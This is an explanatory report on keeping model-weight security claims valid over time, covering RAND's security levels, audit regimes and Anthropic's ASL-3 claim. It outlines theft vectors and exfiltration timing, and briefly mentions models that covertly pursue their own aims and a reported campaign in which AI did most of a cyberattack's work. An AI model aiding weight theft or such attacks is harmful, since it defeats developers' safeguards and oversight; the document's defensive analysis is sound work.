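# Keeping Model-Weight Security Claims Valid Over Time: Continuous Assurance and Point-in-Time Audit

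## What a model-weight security claim says

Model weights are the numbers that store what an AI model has learned in training. A large model has billions of them. A company that trains a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best models of its time, often keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access to the model. Customers send in text and get text back without receiving the weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, outside the company's control.

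A model-weight security claim is a developer's statement that it has protected specific weights, at specific sites, against theft by a specific class of attackers over a specific period. The developer may also use the claim as part of its argument for running a powerful model. A point-in-time audit examines the protective measures as they stand on one date, but the facts the claim depends on keep changing as staff leave, data centres open, and researchers publish flaws in hardware. Continuous assurance means gathering and judging evidence for as long as the model is in operation, with a rule for what happens to the claim when the evidence changes. How much of each a developer needs depends on exactly what it claims.

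### Why theft undoes the safeguards

A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard is stored in the weights. The developer also uses filters, monitors usage and can close accounts, but these safeguards run on its own servers. A thief who loads the weights onto other machines escapes them immediately. The stolen model is still trained to refuse, but the thief can remove that safeguard too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes an adversary who strips out the safeguards and redistributes an unconstrained version at scale.

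Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, already show the effect. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Stolen weights could be worse because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that pushes a developer towards caution.

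The costs also favour the thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

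Once a copy of a model's weights is out, nobody can recall it. By early 2024, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked, according to RAND, which cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true only if a leak does not count as a theft, which is a reason for a security claim to specify whether it covers both.

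### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's 2024 report also supplied the terms for grading protection. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. The simpler ones include exploiting outdated software and tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include attacks through suppliers, bribery, extortion, listening to a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and even a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems.

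RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. It asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class. For example, RAND (2024) wrote in its announcement of the report that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have a more than 80 percent chance.

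The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. A measure against a given vector first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer worried only about criminals can leave them aside. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

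| Level | Attackers the level is meant to stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, cloud providers' data centres |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, mandatory external reviews |
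| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, insiders, terrorist organisations, industrial spies | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, hardware that hides data from the machine's operator |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, and measures not yet feasible in 2024 |

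The scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. The 20 and 80 percent in RAND's example therefore don't apply to a developer that has reached SL3, and RAND gives no figure for that case. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. RAND offers the levels as information for security teams, not as a complete standard or compliance regime, and calls deciding which real systems meet them "challenging and even controversial". A developer's announcement that it has reached SL3 is therefore a judgement that another competent assessor might dispute.

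### Where the claim enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its main claim might be that offering model M to the public does not unacceptably increase the risk of a biological attack. The argument breaks this into smaller claims that would together make it true, such as that M's safeguards block dangerous requests and that nobody can run M without the safeguards. Test results can support the first of these, and access logs, auditors' reports and attempted break-ins by hired testers can support the second. A defeater is a fact that removes the support for a claim or shows it to be false.

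The claim that nobody can run M without its safeguards depends on weight security. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on models that might covertly pursue aims of their own, makes this dependence explicit. An argument from safeguards assumes that they are always in force, and theft is a major way for that assumption to fail, since a thief can redeploy the system without them. The test results would still be accurate after such a theft, but they would not apply to the stolen copy.

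The paper adds the condition that security must match adversaries' interest in the system, and that interest grows with the system's capabilities. This makes the claim harder to keep true, because protection that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for its successor on the same servers.

### The five parts of a claim

An example of a model-weight security claim is that, for the next year, the weights of model M are protected against organised cybercrime at every site where they are stored or run. This claim specifies an asset, a set of sites, an attacker and a period. It also carries an unstated degree of confidence.

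A security claim can realistically name organised cybercrime as the attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, as relayed in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

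The claim in the example covers only the weights. It leaves out the training data, the source code and what RAND, in a companion report, calls algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival who stole those might build something comparable without obtaining M's weights. RAND's list of attack vectors also includes distillation, in which an attacker trains a second model on the answers of the first without obtaining its weights. A careful claim would specify whether it covers distillation, and whether "the weights of model M" includes the fine-tuned and compressed versions that a developer makes from M.

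RAND divides the sites into five environments: training, research on the finished model, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. Because the claim includes the word "every", a single forgotten backup is enough to make it false, however good the main data centre is. An additional, less secure copy is one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, and RAND therefore treats centralising all copies on a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other forms of security.

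The attacker is perhaps the hardest part of the claim to define. Organised cybercrime falls in OC3, but so do disgruntled employees, terrorist organisations and industrial spies. RAND grouped them because defending against each costs about the same, while acknowledging that the measures overlap only in part, and it built SL3 from all of those measures combined. The illustrative claim covers only organised cybercrime, so it is narrower than a claim to SL3. The developer still cannot ignore insiders, because a criminal group can bribe or extort an employee or get its own candidate hired, and all three are on RAND's list. The claim does not cover an employee who acts alone.

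RAND's definitions describe a system that can thwart certain attackers but do not specify for how long. A developer who adds "for the next year" is therefore making a forecast. RAND explicitly presents its feasibility scores as current estimates and warns that some could change substantially.

RAND's definitions of SL1 to SL4 all say "can likely thwart", and a reader might assume the illustrative claim also means "likely". But a system that is likely to thwart any one attempt may not be likely to thwart every attempt in a year. If *n* independent attempts each have probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 64 percent for twenty attempts at 5 percent each. Real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from the ones they notice and attackers reuse what they find, so the figure illustrates only that the risk rises with repeated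 attempts. A claim that covers a year should therefore state the confidence that every attempt in that year will be thwarted.

### What the newer standards require

RAND returned to the third level in August 2026 with *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which proposes 262 controls, meaning technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit theft. The researchers adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to address 31 highly feasible attack vectors. A developer should be able to introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months. If it checks each control as it goes in, the oldest evidence may be almost a year old when the last control is ready and a one-year claim begins.

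RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 specifies which checks to repeat but is loose about how often. It lists ongoing penetration testing, "frequent" searches for signs that an intruder is already inside, "frequent" comparison of systems with a known good configuration, and routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices. One developer could read "frequent" as weekly and another as quarterly, and both could believe they comply.

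Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest security level, in March 2026. They write for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Their adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against it, they propose "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones inside a network that has no external connections. They write only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such operations, which is weaker than the "likely" used for the lower levels.

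The draft covers 43 controls from the NIST catalogue, chosen because they take years to prepare, and leaves most others to later versions. Several of the 43 come with a rule for checking again:

- Organisations review the risk rating of every position annually, and also when its duties or access change significantly.
- They rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity tier and every 13 months at the highest, and sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring throws up a triggering event.
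- They assess components before accepting, modifying or updating them, and assess suppliers continuously.
- They continuously verify remote attestation, the signed hardware report that shows a distant party which hardware, firmware and software are running.
- They test whether data can leak out of the network, at an interval that each organisation sets for itself.

These rules are more definite than anything in the 2024 benchmark, but each applies to a person, a supplier or a component. Version 0.1 has no rule for when an organisation must reconsider its claim to meet SL5 as a whole, and it includes nothing from the NIST catalogue's section on assessing controls. The intervals are not especially short either. Someone with the most sensitive access who was screened the day before a one-year claim began might not be screened again that year unless something triggered it. The draft also lets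 an organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list among their open questions whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, proposes a more demanding form of repetition. US government agencies would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter in "live-fire" exercises, using physical intrusion, insider credentials and software flaws unknown to the vendor. These exercises would test the whole claim at once, which a schedule of separate checks cannot do. They would need a government willing to run them, and Nevo is thinking of the most capable attackers. A developer defending against organised crime could commission a less demanding exercise.

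### What can change without an edit

Suppose the developer signs the illustrative claim on 1 January and never changes its wording. If the developer has rented another data centre by June and stores or runs the weights there, "every site where they are stored or run" now includes a building that no assessor has seen. The meaning of "organised cybercrime" can change too, because it refers to whatever criminal groups can do at the time of reading. RAND expects new attack vectors to appear and existing ones to become more accessible, so the same term can later describe a stronger opponent.

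The asset changes less, because M is a particular set of numbers, but staff may produce variants of M, and more people can gain access to the weights even without a new site. As the period runs down, the evidence gathered before January gets older. Confidence depends on all of this and should fall as the evidence ages, unless somebody collects more.

A security claim can lose its support even while the control it relies on stays in place. For example, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that a theft would take impractically long even if nobody noticed it. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and at one megabit per second, two terabytes take about 185 days to leave. If engineers raise the cap to ten megabits per second to relieve a bottleneck, the same theft takes under 19 days, and if they also compress the model to a quarter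 of its size, it takes under five. The draft acknowledges that the control assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary, and that an organisation for which this does not hold needs other controls. An auditor who found the cap in place and working in January could correctly record "rate limit: installed". If engineers then made both changes, that entry would still be correct in June, although a theft would take days instead of months.

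## What an audit proves, and for how long

The auditor who recorded "rate limit: installed" had checked one control on one day. Another assessor might have checked how the limit behaved over the previous year, or hired someone to try to bypass it. Automatic monitoring could have shown the day engineers raised it. A developer can cite any of these checks to support a security claim, but each gives different evidence, and some of it goes out of date much faster than the rest.

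### One date: SOC 2 Type 1

The SOC 2 Type 1 report is a common point-in-time audit in the technology industry. SOC 2 is an American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) scheme in which an independent firm examines a company's controls against the institute's criteria for security and, in some reports, other matters such as privacy. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives an opinion on whether management has described the system accurately and whether the controls, as designed, would meet the company's commitments if they worked.

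METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) is a published example of a point-in-time audit. It covers the platform on which METR, a non-profit, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The audit firm, Insight Assurance, judged the controls as of 1 August 2025 and signed its opinion on 16 December, when the findings were four and a half months old. It found the design adequate on the conditions that METR's controls operated effectively on 1 August and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied the controls that METR's design assumes. Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's services. METR's description of the platform leaves out developer sandboxes (separate areas for trying out code). It lists regular penetration tests among METR's commitments, but an opinion on design is not evidence that anyone carried them out.

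METR's report makes no claim about protecting a frontier developer's weights, and limits like these are normal for a Type 1 report. These limits would matter more if a developer used such a report to support the claim that it protects model M against organised cybercrime at every site. That claim would have to cover any weights its cloud provider stores and any copy a researcher has left in a sandbox.

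### A past period: SOC 2 Type 2

A period audit checks, usually by sampling, whether controls worked throughout a past period. SOC 2 Type 2 reports come from audits of this kind and include the auditor's tests of the controls and the results, as the AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) shows. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a typical test in which the auditor samples employees who left during the period and checks whether the company revoked their access.

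The period a Type 2 report covers can be short. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide from the audit firm Wolf & Company, gives a range of six to 18 months, with 12 months being common. Discourse (2026), a maker of forum software, published a Type 2 report covering the 12 months to 31 May 2026. Windsor Group AG's *SOC 2 Report* (2026), also Type 2, covers only the three months from 20 February to 20 May. If a company reviews access to its systems once a quarter, a three-month audit may have only one review to test.

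Sampling works well for common faults and poorly for rare ones. Suppose 200 people leave a developer in a year, the developer fails to close the accounts of two of them, and an auditor checks 25 of the leavers at random. The auditor will miss both open accounts about three times in four. In many businesses two failures in 200 would be a minor exception, but one open account could make a weight-security claim false.

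An auditor also cannot sample what is missing from the company's own lists. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) ask auditors to compare a developer's inventory of models with its training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. That comparison could reveal an unlisted version of a model, but it might not reveal a second copy of a listed version.

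Even a thorough Type 2 report describes the past. Auditors routinely warn readers against extending their conclusions into the future, and the auditor's report on IBM includes such a warning even though it covers how controls operated as well as how they were designed. Audits also vary in quality. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) argues that an auditor with a "checklist mentality" may miss changes that call for new controls. KPMG sells audits and has an interest in persuading clients to pay for better ones, but the risk is real for a developer whose systems change several times a year.

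### The three-year cycle of ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, reviews and controls with which an organisation manages the security of its information. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate. Certification bodies have to follow rules of their own, which Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission has turned into a checklist. The cycle runs as follows:

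- The initial audit has two stages. Auditors first review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready, then check whether it has put the system into practice.
- Auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify.
- In the third year, before the certificate expires, they carry out a recertification audit of the whole system.

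Surveillance audits happen on site and need not cover the full system, but they must cover any changes, the failings that earlier audits found, and the organisation's continuing control of its operations. European Accreditation (2022), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, ruled that auditors may not limit a surveillance visit to documents and records. After the first visit, the checklist requires surveillance once per calendar year, which taken alone would allow almost two years between visits, from January of one year to December of the next.

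Someone who sees only the certificate can't tell when an auditor last visited. Some certification bodies had been issuing one-year certificates, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) requires a certificate to show the end of the three-year cycle, and allows it to state that validity depends on annual surveillance. A certificate can therefore carry a date almost three years ahead, and a reader who assumes the security claim holds until that date will overestimate how recent the evidence is.

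The audit may not have covered every site either. ISO 27001 auditors follow the rules in ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024. *Transition requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, set 31 March 2026 as the deadline for certification bodies to apply these rules to all their clients. The rules allow auditors to visit a sample of sites if the organisation manages all of them centrally under one system, according to the Innovation and Technology Commission's *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025). Auditors choose the sample partly by judgement and partly at random, and they must visit every site with significant risks before they certify. A data centre that stores frontier weights should count as such a site, but only if the developer's risk assessment identifies its risks as significant.

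The developer also decides, through its own risk assessment, which attackers matter. Auditors check that the organisation assessed its risks consistently, chose controls to match, and met the objectives of its own security policy. None of this requires it to plan for organised cybercrime, let alone state attackers. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate and still fall well short of SL3, the RAND level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The certificate may also have little to do with weights, which is why the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors in its guidelines to confirm that any SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report covers the training environments and deployment infrastructure.

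Unlike a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certification comes with a rule for what happens when the evidence changes. The organisation must tell its certification body without delay about matters such as new owners, new sites, and changes in key staff. The body can then audit it at short notice. If the organisation has seriously failed to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit, the body suspends the certificate, which is invalid until the organisation resolves the problem.

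### An attempted break-in

In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a system with the owner's permission, within agreed limits and for an agreed time, and report how far they got. They find weaknesses that an auditor working from a checklist can miss, such as two minor flaws that together give access to a server. A successful attack shows that at least one way in exists. If the testers reached the weights using only methods available to organised criminals, the claim that the weights were secure against such criminals was false.

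A failed attack attempt shows much less. If each attempt had a 26 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would still all fail about 5 percent of the time. To show that the chance is much lower than 26 percent, a developer needs either many more tests or another kind of evidence. Testers also usually have less time than a patient criminal group, and their contract may rule out bribing staff or threatening their families. Nevo's proposed live-fire exercises would remove some of these limits, but someone could still change the system after each exercise ended.

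### Evidence that keeps arriving

Continuous assurance requires both monitoring and a rule for what happens to the claim when the evidence changes. Without such a rule, a dashboard might show that engineers have raised the rate limit from one megabit per second to ten while the security claim stays on the company's website. Under continuous assurance, the developer would have decided beforehand that any increase suspends the claim until somebody has worked out how long a theft would now take.

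In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare how often developers might audit themselves and write that "assurance findings are time-bound." An annual audit is normal for high-risk areas in most industries, but at a frontier developer its findings may lose relevance months before the next one. Quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries because each takes weeks and occupies the people who run the controls. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks. Continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time, can reveal a fault almost immediately, but it needs specialist staff, a large initial investment, and safeguards for the data it collects. Those safeguards matter particularly for model weights, because an audit tool with access to every sensitive system is itself a target.

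These authors expect findings about access controls, logging and weight protection to stay valid longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because companies change their infrastructure more slowly than outsiders invent new ways to manipulate a model. They therefore think an annual audit suits stable controls, and that developers should save more frequent checks for the parts that change fastest.

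Continuous assurance has blind spots too. Sensors (software or devices that report on a system) measure only what they are connected to, so they may miss a copy of the weights on a forgotten machine, and no sensor inside the company measures how skilled its attackers have become. Outsiders also have to trust whoever reads the results. Partly to address this problem, researchers have proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an outside audit can justify.

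### Three ways for a claim to fail

A control can stop working, for example when an engineer switches off an alert during maintenance and forgets to switch it back on, or when a manager stops reviewing access lists because the team is busy. This is the failure that audits handle best, because the auditor can compare how the control behaves with a description of how it should behave. A period audit can find the failure afterwards, and monitoring can find it at once if it covers that control.

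A control can also become inadequate while still working exactly as designed. This happens to the rate limit when engineers compress the model, and it can also happen when attackers improve. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that humans were still directing the cyberattacks that used its model, but by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor who tests each control against its description will pass them all, because the fault is in the argument that connects the controls to the claim. To find it, someone has to redo that argument with current facts.

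Finally, the claim can be false on the day of the audit without anyone knowing. The processors may contain a flaw that no researcher has published, or a backup may be missing from the inventory. Sometimes the evidence exists but the auditor looks in the wrong place. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known flaws in its systems unpatched. A reviewer who read only the documents could have approved a claim that was already false.

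Repeating the same audit more often does not help with a claim that was false from the beginning, because the second auditor will probably miss what the first one missed. When a control breaks in May, the developer has to investigate the period since May, but when someone publishes a flaw that has been in the hardware for three years, the developer has to investigate whether any attacker found it first, and every audit report from those three years needs rereading.

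### How much of the time the claim is false

A simple calculation shows how quickly an audit loses its value. Suppose that changes which make the claim false (breaks, for short) arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. Every *T* years an auditor examines everything, finds every break, and has it repaired the same day. The probability that no break has arrived by time *t* after an audit is e^(−*rt*). The average of this probability from one audit to the next is (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*), which is the share of time the claim is true. The share of time it is false is therefore

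1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*)

With one break every two years on average (*r* = 0.5) and an annual audit (*T* = 1), the claim is false about 21 percent of the time, or about 78 days a year. The chance that it is false rises from zero just after an audit to 39 percent by the day before the next one.

The rate of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Breaks per year | Audit every 3 months | Audit every year | Audit every 3 years |
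|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 21.3% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 21.3% | 56.8% | 83.4% |

The result depends only on the product of *r* and *T*, so a developer whose systems start changing four times as fast has to audit four times as often to keep the same result. The three-year column shows what could happen to a part of an ISO 27001 system that neither surveillance audit covers.

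Suppose the developer adds monitoring that catches 80 percent of breaks within a week, again an illustrative figure. The breaks that monitoring misses occur 0.1 times per year and last until the annual audit, which makes the claim false 4.8 percent of the time. The breaks it catches occur 0.4 times per year and last at most a week, which adds 0.4 × 1/52, or 0.8 percent. The total is about 5.6 percent, slightly better than auditing everything four times a year.

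Nearly all of the remaining 5.6 percent comes from breaks that monitoring misses. If the developer caught the same breaks within a day instead of a week, the total would fall only to about 4.9 percent, whereas catching 90 percent of breaks within a week would lower it to about 3.3 percent. By this measure, monitoring more things helps more than catching breaks faster in the things already monitored.

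The formula assumes that breaks arrive independently at a steady rate, that each one makes the whole claim false, and that the claim stays false until someone repairs the break. A new data centre may cause several breaks at once, which lowers the share of time the claim is false for a given average rate, because the breaks overlap. The rate may also climb from year to year as a company grows. The most generous assumption is that an audit finds every break. If each audit has an 80 percent chance of finding any given break, and missed breaks wait for the next audit, the 21 percent rises in the long run to about 31 percent. The claim would then already be false on the day the auditor signs in about 12 percent of audits.

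### A repair does not recover a copy

The formula assumes that a repair ends the problem. This is roughly right for many security failures, such as a website outage, where the harm mostly stops when the site comes back, or a stolen password, which the company can cancel. It doesn't hold for stolen weights, because the developer can't cancel them, even by retiring model M.

If a thief copies model M's weights during a short lapse in security, the developer can never again claim that those weights are secure, and any safety argument that depended on the claim fails too. Repairs may allow the developer to make a new claim about its next model. The stolen copy may matter less as better models appear, but it can still give any dangerous help that M could give at the time of the theft.

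After closing a lapse, the developer must also find out whether anyone exploited it. That requires records from the time of the lapse, and if the control that failed was logging, there may be none. Suppose logging failed in June and left no records. An auditor who visits the following January can correctly report that logging works, but nobody can determine whether the weights were stolen in June. The developer should then have less confidence in its security claim than it had before the lapse, even though every control is working again.

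The chance that a theft has happened only grows over time, unlike the share of time that a claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that each break gives an attacker a 10 percent chance of completing a theft before someone closes it. With one break every two years, the chance of at least one theft is about 5 percent in the first year and 14 percent over three years. A good audit result at the end of the third year does not lower that figure unless the auditor also finds evidence that no theft took place.

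A developer that relies on detection has to notice a theft and stop it before the copy is complete, so speed matters more than the share-of-time calculation suggested. With the raised rate limit and the compressed model, a thief could finish in under five days, and an alarm raised within a week could be too late. Over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, copying two terabytes of uncompressed weights would take about four and a half hours.

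## A published claim followed over time: Anthropic's ASL-3 security, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published a model-weight security claim and restated it several times. The claim rests on the company's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which it activated in May 2025. Four things could have changed with each new document: the facts the claim depends on, the attackers and sites it covers, its wording, and the evidence for it. Comparing only the wording misses much of what happened.

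### May 2025: the original claim

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matches safeguards to a model's abilities, and requires ASL-3 protection for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the standard as a precaution.

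The standard, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard's list of these attackers includes hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some of Anthropic's own employees, and broad, untargeted state-sponsored programmes. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

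Anthropic justified these two exclusions by saying that it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. This justification depended on the model's capabilities, so it could stop holding for a more capable model even if Anthropic's security stayed the same.

A footnote narrows the part about employees. The claim covers theft by "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not by "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it for a limited time. It therefore leaves out the employees who could steal the weights most easily. Some of the controls still hinder them, since anyone who wants access to the weights needs a colleague's approval.

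The May 2025 version clearly states two of the five parts of a claim, the asset and the attackers. It also covers sites run by other companies, because the standard requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the criteria in a partner's environment. It describes its confidence level as "highly protected", without a number. It has no end date, and Anthropic reserved the right to return to weaker protections if it found that Opus 4 did not need the stronger ones.

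As evidence, Anthropic described some of its more than 100 new controls. It singled out limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, two-person approval for access, a rule that only pre-approved software can run on staff devices, and stricter review of changes to sensitive code. It called the data limits "preliminary". It also listed certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001.

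Under the standard, roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees were expected to work on security or closely related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2 percent. This share is one of the few figures in the claim that an outsider could follow over time, and it was close to the bottom of the expected range. If total staff grew by 4 percent and none of the new employees worked on security or related tasks, the share would fall to 5 percent.

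The standard required Anthropic only to plan audits, so the company could comply before anyone had audited the finished controls. The plans were expected to include independent validation of the risk assessment, a sampling-based audit of whether the controls worked, and periodic attacks by testers with established reputations. Outside auditors had already examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements that Anthropic called important.

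Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, which means some controls did not apply everywhere on the day the claim took effect. It did not publish how many exceptions there were or whether any affected systems that held weights. A single exception could matter more than most of the 100 controls if it let someone copy the weights without a second person's approval.

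### Late 2025: whose employees count as insiders?

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. In late 2025 a public dispute arose over whether the security claim covers the staff of these cloud partners.

The standard's list of attackers includes corporate espionage teams, which arguably covers Anthropic's cloud partners. A cloud company that competes with Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in its models. If that company also operates the machines on which the weights run, its engineers may be able to reach the weights without breaking in. The standard makes no exception for attackers who operate the hardware. On this reading, Anthropic met its standard only if its partners could not take the weights even with their senior managers' approval, which would be a very demanding condition.

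The wording also supports a narrower reading. The standard defines insiders by their access to systems that process weights and does not specify who employs them, so a cloud administrator with that access could count as a sophisticated insider, whom the claim excludes. Whether the claim covers an administrator who copies the files therefore depends on whether they are classed as a member of a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, or as an insider.

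Anthropic says it addresses the general problem by requiring partners to implement equivalent security controls, including multi-party review of code, role-based access, audit logs, penetration testing and protections against insider threats. These controls would help against an employee acting alone, but much less against a partner whose management had decided to take the weights, because the partner operates the controls. RAND doesn't ask for hardware that hides data from a machine's operator until SL4, so a developer could meet much of the SL3 benchmark and still have to trust its cloud provider.

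The narrow reading makes the claim easier to satisfy but less useful in a safety case, where it doesn't matter who employs the thief. The dispute arose because people disagreed about the scope of the same text, not because of a new fact or document. Anthropic could have settled this with a sentence stating whether it trusts its hosts or defends against them.

### February 2026: a goal without a checklist

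In February 2026, Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote that earlier versions had defined ASL-3 through high-level goals and specific lists of required controls, and that it had found the lists "overly rigid". Anthropic kept the goal of being highly protected against most attackers, with nearly the same exclusions.

| Attacker | May 2025 | February 2026 |
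|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, hacktivists, corporate spies | Covered | Covered |
| Terrorist organisations | Covered | Neither named nor excluded |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | Excluded | Excluded |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted attacks | Covered | Unclear |
| State programmes targeting Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded |
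| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Excluded | Excluded |

The entry is unclear because two appendices do not quite match. One excludes only state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, so untargeted state attacks would be covered. The other describes the protections as aimed at non-state actors. Anthropic's May 2025 summary used similar shorthand, but the full standard published with it made the scope clear.

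Anthropic's reason for leaving out the strongest attackers changed more than the list did, shifting from the model's abilities to the company's defences. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would not add much to what well-resourced states could already do. In February it wrote that defending against nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Someone who relied on the claim in a safety case could have accepted the first reason and still objected to the second, because the second leaves open that a state could steal the weights and gain something dangerous from them.

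A fixed list has drawbacks. A company can comply with every item while its claim becomes false, as the rate-limit example showed, and staff may maintain a control only because it is listed, even after it stops helping. But outsiders can check a list more easily than a goal. The new definition has no expected share of security staff, no audit criterion and no clause on partners' environments, any of which could have given a critic something specific to ask about. The old list was not especially rigid, though, since much of it consisted of measures Anthropic "expected" to include.

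In place of required controls, Anthropic described ten notable ones:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- a second employee's approval for access to weights
- pre-approved software only on employee devices
- physical security keys for logging in
- access only from approved, company-managed devices
- technical blocks on saving weights outside approved cloud storage
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
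- separation between networks of different sensitivity
- central monitoring with automatic detection of unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved networks

Most of these had appeared in the 2025 report in some form. A few became more specific, such as the hourly limit on privileged sessions, which the 2025 report had described only as session timeouts. The evidence about outside frameworks became vaguer. Anthropic had previously reported achieving SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, but now wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with them. This does not imply that it lost a certificate, but a claim of alignment is weaker evidence than an auditor's decision.

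The February report also improved the claim by adding a reporting schedule, which the 2025 version lacked. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers all its models, including those it uses only internally. Regular reports still fall short of continuous assurance, because neither the schedule nor the list of controls specifies what happens to the claim if a control fails between reports.

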